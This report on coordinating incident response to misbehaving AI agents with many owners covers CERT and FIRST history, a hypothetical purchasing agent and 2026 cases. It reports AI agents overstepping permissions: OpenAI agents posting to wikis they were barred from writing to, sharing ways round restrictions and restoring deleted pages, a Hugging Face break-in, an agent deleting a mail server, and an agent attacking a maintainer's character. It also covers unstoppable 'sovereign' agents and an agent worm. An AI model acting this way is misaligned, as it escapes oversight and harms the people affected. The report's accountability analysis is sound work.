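# Coordinating responses to misbehaving AI agents across many vendors and owners

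## Agents without a single owner

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, email or code. For example, an agent can draft a refund letter, send it and pay out the refund, while a chatbot can draft the letter for a person to send. Agents sometimes take harmful or unauthorized actions that nobody told them to take. Several organizations may each have supplied part of a misbehaving agent, and thousands more may be running copies of it, so these organizations need to coordinate their response.

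Computer security has institutions for a related problem, weaknesses in software. When someone finds a weakness, they can report it to a response team, a shared public list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) gives it an identifier, and disclosure rules set how long the finder keeps it secret while the vendor prepares a fix. These arrangements were developed for products that have a vendor and weaknesses that an attacker can exploit, but an agent may misbehave without an attacker's involvement and may not have a single vendor.

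Definitions of "agent" still vary. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, told the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that they generally describe a system that can decide what actions to take and then take them on a user's behalf. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test to choose the 30 widely used products it documents. An agent had to work with little oversight, pursue high-level goals (in practice, make at least three tool calls on its own), change things in its environment instead of only conversing, and handle vague instructions across different tasks.

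### The parties behind an agent

A hypothetical agent that orders stock for shops helps distinguish the parties. It runs on an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run outside the developer's control. Another firm has tuned the model for purchasing. The agent also uses an open-source framework and a third firm's tool server. About 5,000 retailers each run their own copy and give it 200 tasks a day. In 1 of every 10,000 tasks, the agent cancels a supplier order without being asked.

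| Party | Role | In the purchasing example |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains the model | The organization that released the open-weight model |
| Fine-tuning firm | Trains the model further for a narrower job | The firm that tuned it for purchasing |
| Framework maintainer | Writes the software that turns the model's output into plans, memory and tool calls | An open-source project |
| Tool provider | Runs the service through which the agent acts | The firm whose server places and cancels orders |
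| Deployer | Runs the agent for its own purposes | Each of the 5,000 retailers |
| Cloud host | Rents out the machines | Whichever company each retailer pays |
| User | Gives the agent its tasks | The retailer's purchasing staff |

The supplier is the affected party, someone outside the agent's chain of owners whose systems or interests the agent touched. The table does not include it.

Real chains can be longer. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that several deployers may work on one system, in sequence or side by side, and that no actor in the chain has a complete picture of it. Chains can also be much shorter. OpenAI controls both the model and the surrounding software of its ChatGPT Agent, and Staufer and colleagues found that it can see the setting in which the agent works. A complaint about that agent would obviously go to OpenAI. HubSpot, a business software company,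 builds its Breeze agents on OpenAI's models and leaves much of the configuration to customers, who cannot inspect the model. Because HubSpot cannot anticipate every use either, a complaint about a Breeze agent could go to at least three parties, including OpenAI, HubSpot and the customer.

Regulators lean toward treating the deployer as the owner, according to *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), but the practitioners it quotes doubt that deployers can keep a human watching every agent and every decision. The European Union's AI Act divides duties among model providers, system providers and deployers. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) defends this division because a model provider cannot foresee risks that arise only once someone combines the model with particular tools, while some faults are easier to correct in the model than in every product built on it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026)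 adds that a record naming a downstream firm as owner does not by itself make that firm responsible for layers it cannot control.

The party held liable may not be able to fix the model. A court could hold one retailer liable for a cancelled order, and that retailer could switch off its copy of the purchasing agent, but it could not correct the tuned model for everyone else. The other 4,999 copies would keep running.

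### Behavioral failures, vulnerabilities and misuse

The cancelled orders are a behavioral failure, which is harmful or unauthorized action that comes from how an agent behaves, not from an attacker's break-in. A vulnerability is a weakness in a product that an attacker can exploit to break its security. Misuse is a person's deliberate harmful use of the system. A "flaw" is more broadly any defect worth reporting in an AI system, whether or not an attacker is needed to trigger it. An incident is an event that caused harm or breached limits. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not, as when the agent tries to cancel an order while the tool server is down.

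*AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at a NIST workshop in May 2026, proposes two categories of AI incident. In the first, the AI is the object of an attack in which someone without lawful authority jeopardizes the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, for example by stealing a model, poisoning its training data or planting instructions in what it reads. In the second, the AI is the subject, meaning the source of the harm. This category includes any incident where the development, use or malfunction of an AI system caused harm, so it covers both a criminal who gets a model's help with a weapon and a model that hallucinates or games the measure of its success.

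A behavioral failure is a malfunction, which that second category groups with misuse. The grouping is awkward for anyone planning a response, because a provider that detects misuse can close the offender's account, whereas the purchasing agent's 5,000 retailers are all using it as intended. NIST's planned guidance on misuse and malfunction will focus on harm to national security and public safety, where lost stock orders would presumably be a low priority.

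The older federal definition of a cybersecurity incident fits agents even less well, because it applies to events "without lawful authority". Anthropic gave the example of a user who tells an agent to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a specific person. The user means only the messages that meet both conditions, but the agent deletes every message that meets either, using access the user had granted. All seven illustrations in NIST's guide to incident response begin with "an attacker". Microsoft raised the same objection, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), a summary of comments sent to NIST. The definition would also miss the purchasing agent, since each retailer gave it the power to cancel orders.

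Anthropic went further and described these as failures in which nothing malfunctioned, a description that a company selling agents has reasons to prefer. Two months later, Raunak and Cihon put much the same class of events under the heading "malfunction", but the supplier has lost its order whichever term is used.

Misbehaving agents may also harm parties other than their operators. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) points out that conventional security reporting assumes the operator of the attacked system is the victim. The paper distinguishes security, which protects an AI system from malicious outsiders, from safety, which protects outsiders from the AI system. An operator that is also the victim has a strong reason to report the problem and fix it. But when a retailer's agent cancels an order, the loss falls first on the supplier, and the retailer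 may not notice until a shelf is empty.

From outside, a security incident can look the same as a harmful event that involves no attack. The supplier sees only that its order has been cancelled. Somebody might have hidden an instruction in an invoice that the purchasing agent read, which would make the cancellation a security incident. For this reason, the OECD's *When it comes to AI incidents* argues that safety reports need a clear path into the security process. It observes that all security incidents are harmful events, though many harmful events involve no attack.

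### Four ways an owner can be missing

Gaps in ownership most often arise because an agent is built from several firms' parts and each firm answers only for its own. Most of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues studied relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families, and only the leading American labs and Chinese developers ran their own models. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent that deleted its owner's entire mail server at another person's request, without the owner's knowledge. Responsibility could lie with the person who asked, the agent itself, the owner who had set no access controls, the framework developers who gave the agent unrestricted command access, or the provider whose training left the model open to such requests. The paper leaves the question open. After a failure, each supplier of the purchasing agent's parts might truthfully report that its own part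 works, because, as Pustozerova and colleagues observe, a failure can arise from the interaction of components that each perform as expected.

In other cases an owner exists but the people affected cannot tell who it is. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* recounts one such case from February 2026. An agent submitted code to Matplotlib, a widely used Python library. After Scott Shambaugh rejected the code, the agent researched him and published an article attacking his character. The agent's operator eventually came forward, but anonymously. The operator had switched between several companies' models, so that no one company could see everything the agent did, and had left it running for six days after the article appeared. Shambaugh put the odds at 75 percent that the agent had acted without direction, 20 percent that the operator had ordered or approved the attack, and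 5 percent that a human had posed as an AI. Either of the last two would make the event misuse, and he could not rule them out because he had no activity logs beyond the agent's public actions.

Such anonymity takes no special effort. Staufer and colleagues found that 21 of their 30 agents had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI, and only 7 published stable technical identifiers that a website could check. Even a large company's agents can go unrecognized for months. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* that OpenAI's agents left more than 15,000 edits on a German programming wiki before researchers noticed in late August 2026.

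An agent can also effectively lack an owner because it has too many. The 5,000 retailers together run a million tasks a day, so a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 produces about 100 unwanted cancellations daily, or 36,500 a year. A single retailer sees one roughly every 50 days, and more than half see none in a given month. To each retailer, a cancellation looks like a clerk's mistake. A supplier that sells to hundreds of these retailers may notice the pattern first. The agent would even pass a demanding reliability test. It avoids this error in 99.99 percent of its tasks, and Princeton's comment to NIST put the reliability that critical infrastructure needs at 99.9 to 99.999 percent, according to the Technology Policy Institute's summary.

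The trouble arises when there are many agents and no one can change them all. Muse, an agent system from Meta, quickly passed four million users (Matias and Zhang, *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, 2026), but Meta runs it and can change it for everyone. No one can do that for an open-weight model. Its developer cannot observe what happens on other people's machines, which is why Matias and Zhang want incident reporting to span the whole deployment chain. The conditions for a shared failure already exist, with hundreds of thousands of agent tools deployed and downloaded by early 2026. However, the best-documented behavioral failures of that year involved a single agent or one company's agents, so a case on the scale of the purchasing example remains a projection from known conditions.

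Finally, an agent may no longer be under anyone's control. Some people build toward this on purpose. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes "sovereign" agents that keep their own cryptographic keys in a sealed part of a processor, where not even the deployer can inspect or stop them. Spore.fun, launched in 2024, is a small live example. Its agents hold their own funds, issue crypto tokens to pay their running costs and produce successor agents. Somebody usually still profits from a sovereign agent, and *Agent Inheritance Protocol* is concerned with agents that outlive that person. The law attributes an agent's acts to its developer, deployer or operator, but *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) expects this to become harder as agents produce offspring and drift from their original design. As one option, it considers giving such agents a legal identity, so that courts could fine them or require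 them to carry insurance.

Control could also lapse by accident or through an attack. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) demonstrated a self-spreading agent on a test network. The agent needs no commercial AI service, so no AI provider's controls apply to it. This is evidence that such an agent is technically feasible, but it does not show that ownerless agents are at large. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) reports that AI systems have broken into outside systems and broken out of containment, but considers full escape still hypothetical.

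The agents that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in 2026 had an identifiable owner, OpenAI. *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes skeptics who stress that those agents were working toward goals people had set. It also reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that a swarm of agents could be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. Apart from small experiments such as Spore.fun, agents that nobody controls are mostly a future possibility, whereas assembled agents and hidden owners are already common.

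### The steps of a response

Suppose a supplier notices that orders from several retailers have vanished. It needs someone to call, but it may be outside the constituency of every response team (the defined group of organizations that a team serves). Next it has to find the agent's owner, and the order number identifies the retailer but not the firms that tuned the model or run the tool server. Someone then has to stop the agent, but each retailer can stop only its own copy. To investigate, someone must collect traces, which are records of an agent's inputs, reasoning, messages, tool calls and permissions, and several companies may hold parts of the same trace.

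If the investigators can name the failure, they can treat a hundred scattered complaints a day as reports of one problem. They must then decide whom to tell and when. Each day they wait, there will be another hundred cancellations, even if no attacker ever learns of the flaw. The tuning firm, the framework maintainers and the tool provider have to coordinate, since any of them might be able to prevent the cancellations and each might prefer to leave it to another. The repair has to reach 5,000 copies that the model's developer cannot update remotely. Finally, those involved have to share what they learned with the people who run other agents on the same model, framework or tool server, most of whom will never have heard of the purchasing agent.

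## Incident response teams

A supplier whose orders have vanished needs someone to call. After a break-in, it would usually call an incident response team, which takes reports of security problems and helps a defined set of organizations deal with them. The best-known team was formed in 1988, after one program disrupted much of the internet and nobody had the job of responding.

### The Morris worm

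Around 5 p.m. on November 2, 1988, Cornell University detected a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer without anyone's help. Robert Morris, a graduate student there, had written it. The worm exploited weaknesses in common network software, guessed weak passwords and slowed many machines badly. According to Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988* (2015), it hit about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the internet at the time.

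Programmers at Berkeley, MIT and elsewhere analyzed the worm on their own initiative. Berkeley posted a first fix early the next morning, over the same network the worm was spreading through. The chronology in the Department of Defense's *Summary Report of the Executive After Action Assessment Team* (1988) shows that news traveled unevenly, with a warning posted from Harvard taking 26 hours to reach MIT. Some sites disconnected from the network to protect themselves, which also cut them off from fixes sent over it.

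The worm was largely gone within 48 hours. On November 8, more than 75 researchers and administrators met to review the response, and they credited the cure to an "old boy network" of computer scientists, not to government staff. FIRST, an association of response teams founded later, describes the same response as isolated and uncoordinated, with duplicated effort and conflicting solutions. Both accounts can be true, because the informal experts worked fast but a site's chances of hearing from them depended on whom its staff knew.

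The Defense Department's reviewers wanted a national center that would operate around the clock, receive reports and coordinate solutions. It would also verify the source of fixes, since an attacker could disguise a second worm as a fix for the first. The center would handle the press too, because nearly every site had lost a great deal of time to reporters.

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funded much of the early internet, was already working on one. DARPA official William Scherlis had proposed a "National Computer Infection Action Team" in a memo. On November 14, DARPA's Craig Fields ran into Larry Druffel, who headed the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, and the two agreed to start a team in Pittsburgh.

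In December DARPA (1988) announced the Computer Emergency Response Team, with a hub at the institute called the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC). DARPA reasoned that computers and networks varied too much for any single organization to employ all the experts it might need, so the center would put experts in touch with each other and with affected users. DeHart (1989), writing from the institute, told internet users that the center would be a single point of contact, available 24 hours a day, and would supplement the informal experts.

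### The WANK worm and FIRST

DARPA set up CERT/CC for research users of the internet and offered it as a prototype for other communities. The Department of Energy soon formed its own team, the Computer Incident Advisory Capability. According to NIST, this team assessed damage, supplied software patches when necessary and advised sites on recovery. More teams followed, each with its own purpose, funding and reporting requirements.

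In October 1989 the WANK worm spread among computers at NASA and the Department of Energy, displaying an antinuclear slogan. Incident response teams existed by then, but they had trouble working with each other. In response, they founded the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) in 1990. FIRST attributes the teams' difficulties in that period to differences in language, time zone and conventions. It is a federation, so each member keeps its own constituency, and FIRST helps members exchange information.

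FIRST began as a mostly American group and had admitted its first European members by 1992. A 1993 list from FIRST includes the US Air Force's team and a British government team. An undated count in BCS's *Transforming cyber incident response* gives 442 members from 90 countries, including most national teams.

A national team serves a whole country or its government. A company team protects its own company's systems, though some serve customers instead. A product team handles reports of flaws in its company's products, many of them from people outside the company. At an AI developer, the company team would handle a break-in to the servers, and the product team would handle a flaw in the model.

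### How a team handles a report

A team starts by declaring whom it serves and what authority it has. FIRST, for example, lists Britain's National Cyber Security Centre as having jurisdiction over the .gov.uk domain. A team with full authority can order a machine off the network, one with shared authority takes part in that decision, and one with no authority can only advise.

Suppose a university administrator finds a strange program on a mail server and reports it to the national team. The team logs the report, opens a case and confirms that it has the right contact. An analyst then triages the case, judging its urgency by the damage the program could do, whether it is spreading and whether other reports describe the same thing.

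If the case is serious, technical staff examine a copy of the program and the server's logs to work out how it got in. They tell the university's own staff how to remove the program and fix the weakness that let it in, and the university's staff make the repair. They may also warn other constituents without naming the university. If the program came from a server in Brazil, they hand that part of the case to a Brazilian team. If it exploited an unknown flaw in the mail software, they also contact the vendor's product team.

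National and coordinating teams rarely give orders. A team usually knows less about the affected systems than their owner does. A university, for example, knows what else depends on its mail server, so an order from outside to unplug it could do more harm than the intruder. National teams also have no power over servers in other countries, and people report more candidly to a body that cannot punish them. Teams inside companies are the main exception, since an employer can have its own machines unplugged.

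Advice is usually enough because the organization receiving it is also the one being harmed. During the Morris worm outbreak in 1988, for example, nobody had to order laboratories to install the fix from Berkeley.

### Trust between teams

An incident report can embarrass the organization that sends it and help anyone who wants to repeat the attack. Early responders managed these risks by dealing with people they knew. As companies and consultants entered the field, responders could no longer rely on knowing each other, and by 1999 two of the field's leaders were calling for a global system based on agreed rules.

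FIRST's membership rules help teams that have never met work together. According to BCS, members must meet certain standards, submit to inspection and publish their contact details. A team in Japan can then send a case to a team in Poland it has never met.

The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), which FIRST maintains, governs what happens to information after someone shares it. The sender attaches one of these labels:

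| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individual recipients |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organization who need it |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, plus clients of the organization who need it |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

A bank can tell a rival how intruders got into its payment system, mark the message TLP:AMBER+STRICT and expect the rival not to pass it to a newspaper. The label has no legal force of its own, but senders may stop sharing information with a recipient who ignores it. Harmless notices carry labels too. WaterISAC, the information-sharing center for water utilities, marked its *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) TLP:CLEAR.

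### Applying the model to agents

The supplier in the purchasing example does not know the agent's owners. The supplier's national team might take calls from any business in the country, but a team's remit also limits the kinds of events it handles. DARPA created CERT/CC to respond to computer security threats, and an authorized agent cancelling an order is not clearly such a threat.

Teams further along the chain serve parties other than the supplier. Amazon Web Services, for instance, has a customer incident response team that investigates security events on the customer's side of its cloud service. If a retailer ran the purchasing agent there, the team's job would be to help the retailer. Every company in the chain could therefore have a good response team without any of those teams being obliged to help the supplier.

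Product teams are a better precedent because they expect to hear from outsiders. Software vendors, for example, accept reports from researchers who are not customers. The firm that tuned the purchasing model could similarly accept complaints from anyone its agent had harmed, but the supplier would still have to discover that this firm exists.

Teams would also have to change how they triage reports. An analyst who ranks reports one at a time would always put a single cancelled stock order last, because it is trivial compared with a hospital break-in. If suppliers reported all 100 cancellations each day and the reports were split evenly among 20 national teams, each team would see five a day. The teams would have to pool and group the reports before ranking them, and few would do that for complaints about missing stock.

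The team would need scarce expertise for the analysis, and access it may not have. This was already a problem with the Morris worm in 1988. Reviewers noted that the skills for analyzing such a program were specific to each operating system and often existed only at the vendor, which kept its source code private. Berkeley's programmers could repair the software quickly because they had written much of that version of Unix.

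An open-weight model gives investigators more access than a private operating system did, since they can download it. But its parameters are numbers, and investigators can't work out why it cancels orders by reading them. They would probably have to rerun the model until the failure recurred. If it failed once in 10,000 tasks, they would need about 30,000 trial tasks for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one unwanted cancellation. The trials would also have to reproduce the retailers' instructions, tools and permissions.

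Responders who spoke at a May 2026 workshop expect similar trouble with attacks on AI. In NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists*, the workshop's program, Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services notes that recovery requires the engineers who know a model's history, and that they may never have taken part in an incident response. James Perry of the security company CrowdStrike describes AI infrastructure as short-lived and often unlogged.

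Brennen (2026), in *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, warns that finding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks. Brennen, who works at In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit investor that serves US intelligence agencies, recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before deployment. In the purchasing example, if the retailers left the agent running during three weeks of analysis, there would be another 2,100 cancelled orders.

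Brennen also reports an analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents from 1988 to 2021, 95 percent of which involved no attacker. A response team that accepted only attacks would have turned away about 160 of them. The share could be quite different now, because those incidents predate today's agents and the press covers some kinds of failure more than others.

The Traffic Light Protocol would transfer more easily. If a trace from the purchasing agent revealed a retailer's prices, a team could share it with competing model developers under a restrictive label. But the warning itself has to reach 5,000 retailers that nobody has vetted, so in practice it would be public.

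More teams would help with intake and analysis, but advice would be less effective than it was in 1988 because the retailers lose little when the agent fails. Suppose a team finds the cause and advises all 5,000 retailers to switch the agent off. If four in five comply, the remaining 1,000 copies still cancel about 20 orders a day. Another team giving the same advice would change little, because no team has the authority to make the retailers comply. This lack of authority matters less when one company runs the agent centrally, since that company can act alone and has its reputation to protect.

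Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026) describes a US bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, that would let the secretary of homeland security issue emergency orders and fine companies up to $20 million a day for ignoring them. The bill targets companies that operate AI models, but it is unclear whether a shop running a downloaded model would count. Such powers could also make companies less candid, so it would be sensible to keep the official who issues orders separate from the team that takes reports.

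### AI response bodies so far

CERT/CC's parent institute at Carnegie Mellon announced an AI security incident response team in 2023. In 2025, CERT/CC published a note on techniques that bypassed the safety guardrails of several companies' chatbots. Those techniques involve a person deliberately trying to defeat the guardrails, so they are closer to ordinary security work than the case of the purchasing agent is.

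The US government's joint AI security playbook has a similar scope. The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership with industry run by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published it in January 2025 to guide voluntary sharing of information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Raunak and Cihon took their definition of an attack on AI, including the condition "without lawful authority", from this playbook.

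The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further and called for preparation in case AI systems "fail", whatever the cause. It told NIST to work with industry to add AI to the standards, response frameworks and technical capabilities of response teams, including the "fly-away kits" of portable equipment that responders carry to a site. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it also encouraged CISA to update its response playbooks for AI.

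NIST held its workshop on AI incident management on May 14, 2026. It included a panel on roles and responsibilities for AI agents, with speakers from Hugging Face, NIST, the research organization MITRE and the Cloud Security Alliance. Besides the planned guidance on misuse and malfunction, Raunak and Cihon announced an update to existing cybersecurity guidance to cover attacks on AI. The planned guidance and update would not create a team for the supplier to call.

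The Action Plan also proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), modeled on the centers that banks and utilities use to exchange warnings. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the plan assigned it to the Department of Homeland Security, NIST's AI center and the Office of the National Cyber Director. In February 2026, CISA's Nick Andersen called it "a pre-decisional memo" and said he knew of no timeline, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). The government does not appear to have announced a launch since.

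Its attention has shifted to software vulnerabilities. In July 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for vulnerability reports from government and industry. According to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026), Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but does not direct companies to make them. By mid-August CISA had narrowed Gold Eagle's role to sorting reports and removing duplicates before the reports enter VINCE, an existing platform for coordinating disclosure. Faegre Drinker reports doubts about whether CERT/CC can handle the volume of reports that AI now generates. An AI agent's misbehavior would fall outside this system if it involved no exploitable weakness.

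CISA's role is uncertain. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) covers an August report that would make CISA the lead agency for protecting AI models and data centers. By November, however, Geller found CISA missing from public discussion of the administration's new AI task force (*As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026). Experts warned that the task force could struggle to work with critical infrastructure operators without CISA.

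The Coalition for Secure AI (2025), an industry group, adapted NIST's incident response lifecycle to AI and wrote step-by-step playbooks for security staff. They cover poisoned training data, planted instructions, corrupted memory and stolen cloud credentials. All of these incidents start with an attacker, so a retailer whose agent cancels orders unprompted would find little guidance in the playbooks.

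### Existing teams or a new body

Saul argues that existing teams should absorb AI incidents. Responding to them "is not a new discipline", he says, because the established cycle of preparation, detection, containment, recovery and review still applies. Teams do need to learn about new assets and failure modes, and to include AI engineers in their exercises. This position suits Amazon commercially, since it sells cloud and AI services to companies that already use this cycle, but it also spares those companies a second set of procedures. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* similarly recommends that existing centers do the job of the proposed AI-ISAC.

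In a workshop abstract, Kyriakos Lambros of Zenity, a company that secures AI agents, takes an intermediate position, keeping the existing cycle but expecting it to break down in four places. Signs of trouble now appear in the model's reasoning. Containment, which once meant isolating part of a network, has to limit what an agent may do. Recovery has to produce a patch and also evidence for the people who govern the system. Investigators cannot reconstruct events unless someone recorded the right conditions beforehand.

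In *Position*, Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues (2024) say that adapting conventional reporting to AI is "doomed to fail" and propose that an independent third party oversee reporting of AI security incidents and guide the organizations affected. They argue that conventional reporting suits well-defined bugs that a vendor can fix, whereas many AI weaknesses recur across models and have no reliable fix. The cause may lie in training data, reused model parameters or code, and investigators may never prove which. Staff also tend to assume that a problem belongs to another team. Attacks can vary with every query, so incidents could overwhelm procedures that need engineers, lawyers and press officers for each case.

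The paper is about attacks, but much of it applies to the purchasing agent, whose failure could come from the tuned model, the framework or the tool server. Its case against existing institutions is less convincing. CERT/CC could hire people who understand models, and a new organization would face the same lack of fixes and uncertainty about causes.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of more than 20 AI and security leaders. They ranked sharing threat information and incident reports second in importance among AI security priorities, and response frameworks and playbooks third in cost-effectiveness. The first would favor new sharing systems, while existing teams could handle the second, so the survey leaves the choice between the two approaches open. The paper discloses that several of its authors work for companies that could profit from its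 recommendations.

If a separate body handled behavioral failures, the supplier would have to guess whether to call it or the organization that handles attacks, because the two kinds of incident look alike from outside. A wrong guess would waste time. Adding teams can also create new communication problems between them, as the WANK worm showed. It therefore makes sense for existing teams to take the first call and pass behavioral failures to AI specialists, wherever they work. A new body would be worth creating if lawmakers gave it something that CERT/CC lacks, such as a right to obtain traces from every company in the chain or the power to order 5,000 retailers to switch an agent off.

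## Finding and contacting whoever is responsible

After taking the supplier's call, a response team still has to find out who runs the agent. Security teams do the same for network addresses every day, using public records and mailboxes that mostly predate AI agents.

### How security teams find an owner

Suppose a web server receives thousands of password guesses from one internet address. Its administrator can look the address up in a public database. Five regional registries allocate blocks of addresses, and each publishes the name of the organization that holds a block, usually with an email address for complaints. RDAP, the successor to the traditional WHOIS lookup system, returns the same kind of record in a format that software can read more easily.

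Domain names have registration records too, which once gave a name, postal address and phone number for almost anyone who registered a domain. Most of these records have hidden personal details since 2018, when the European Union's data protection law took effect. They still show the registrar (the company the owner used to register the domain) and its abuse contact. Anyone who needs the owner's name has to ask the registrar and give a reason.

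Complaints usually go to an abuse mailbox. A 1997 internet standard set aside "abuse@" for complaints about a network's users and "security@" for security matters, so a stranger can often guess the right address. A company can also publish security.txt, a short text file at a fixed location on its website. The 2022 specification requires at least one way to make contact and an expiry date, so readers can tell when the details may be stale. The file is meant for people who have found a vulnerability in the company's own systems, so complaints about what the network's users do to others still go to the abuse mailbox.

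The IP address that password guesses come from often belongs to a hosting provider, which rents the machine to whoever is making them. The provider can work out which customer was using the address at a given moment, so the administrator of the targeted system sends it the address, the time and a copy of the log. The provider may forward the complaint to the customer or suspend the account, but it normally will not tell the administrator who the customer is.

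All of these methods assume that an address leads to an accountable party. This often fails even without AI. For example, password guesses may come from a hijacked home router whose owner knows nothing about them. The owner can still unplug the router, so the administrator can stop the guesses without learning the attacker's name. An AI agent's address may lead only to a rented machine or a tool server, and a different company may be the one able to change the agent's behavior.

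### The wiki incident

In 2026, OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a German programming wiki that anyone can edit and that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The case is a good test of these methods because one company ran the agents and nearly all of them posted from one cloud provider's addresses.

*OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) gives a timeline. Agents left test edits on one wiki on May 11 and began posting lists of links to another, DseWiki, on May 24. On June 2 a moderator noticed the posts and removed them as spam. The agents' activity surged on June 16, and they made about 13,000 edits over the next week. The moderator kept deleting pages, and the agents made backup copies. The edits stopped on June 22, apart from a last burst on July 1 and 2.

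The agents were working on timed research tasks and used the wiki to exchange answers, sources and advice on getting around restrictions. The researchers who found the posts believe OpenAI had allowed the agents to read the web but not to write on it. Simon (2026), who works in security at Microsoft, notes in *The Crowd in the Machine* that investigators could not tell whether the tasks were part of training or testing.

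Four researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective found the posts in late August, about 12 weeks after the moderator first noticed them. They had started looking for traces of agents online after the Hugging Face break-in, and had asked an AI model what kinds of websites agents might be able to write to. They rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and published a report on September 4.

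Published counts of the edits differ slightly. Seetharaman and Satter reported more than 15,000 on DseWiki in the Reuters article *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) drew on the researchers' report and gave roughly 17,000 there and 18,000 across all the sites in the report. The agents used more than 3,700 names, but as Simon points out, this is not the number of agents. One agent could have used several names, or several agents could have shared one.

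### Tracing the agents to OpenAI

About half of the agents chose names that suggested a link to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". The names are weak evidence of a link, because anyone could have typed them. Simon reports that agents impersonated one another in the OpenAI incidents of 2026, until some of them began signing their messages cryptographically.

The network addresses were more useful. About 98.5 percent of the edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses, as do many other companies. The ordinary next step would have been to send Microsoft a complaint listing the addresses and times, which Microsoft could have matched to a customer's account. But the moderator's problem looked like spam on a dormant hobby site, and few people pursue spam that far.

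The researchers also recognized the speed of the posting and the type of question, which resembled the tests that AI companies give their models. TechSpot says they cited page requests made through ChatGPT as well. The most telling evidence was visits to the wiki from OpenAI's network in San Francisco, which SiliconANGLE says began on June 21, the day before the edits stopped. The date matters because hardly anyone else knew about the edits in June, whereas OpenAI employees might well have visited in response to the news that broke in September.

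Within days, other investigators found similar posts elsewhere. *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* (Satter and Seetharaman) reviewed the work of six individuals and groups. Many had searched for exact strings from the German wiki, the same or similar usernames, or the same obscure questions, such as the prevalence of cancer in Iowa. Some had traced posts to Azure addresses. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) and *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (Axios) reported further counts.

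| Sites | Counted by | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10 | Kenneth DeGraff, a software developer | Satter and Seetharaman |
| At least 12 | Independent researchers | Nolan |
| At least 14 | Swarmchasers, a volunteer group | Axios |
| 18 | Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI | Satter and Seetharaman |
| 23 | The researchers who found the German wiki posts | Satter and Seetharaman |

These lists overlapped, and none was complete. Reuters could not verify every site, and most of the volunteers' finds were a handful of posts each. In one case, agents made close to 30 edits to a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts high school teacher had set up in 2008.

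Matching text can show that two sets of posts have a common source, but not which company ran the agents. According to Axios, the volunteers had not traced most of the newly found sites to any company. The evidence also became easier to fake after September 4, because the researchers had published the agents' names and phrases, which anyone could then copy onto another site. A post dated to June by the site's own records is therefore more convincing than an undated one.

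The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, had the staff and server logs to investigate on its own. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports that the foundation found unpublished edits by OpenAI's agents, failed attempts to misuse a note-taking tool, and millions of automated requests that may have contributed to a partial outage in May. The foundation was troubled by how much effort the investigation took, and a volunteer running a small wiki could hardly do the same.

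### OpenAI's response

OpenAI acknowledged the incident on September 5, the day after the report came out and 95 days after the moderator first noticed the posts. In its statement, reprinted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company referred to "several internet sites" without listing them. It also did not say when it had learned of the posts, as Nolan (2026) notes in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*. Two people familiar with the matter had told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. The June visits suggest that some employees knew much earlier, although the visits do not show how much those employees understood.

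OpenAI said it had stayed silent about the wiki posts because it saw them as another example of behavior it had already documented. It had handled the Hugging Face break-in as a security incident and disclosed it publicly the next day. But it had historically treated misalignment, in which an AI system does not do what people intended, mostly as a subject for research publications. The company conceded that it was "past time" to set standards for sharing such incidents and promised a framework.

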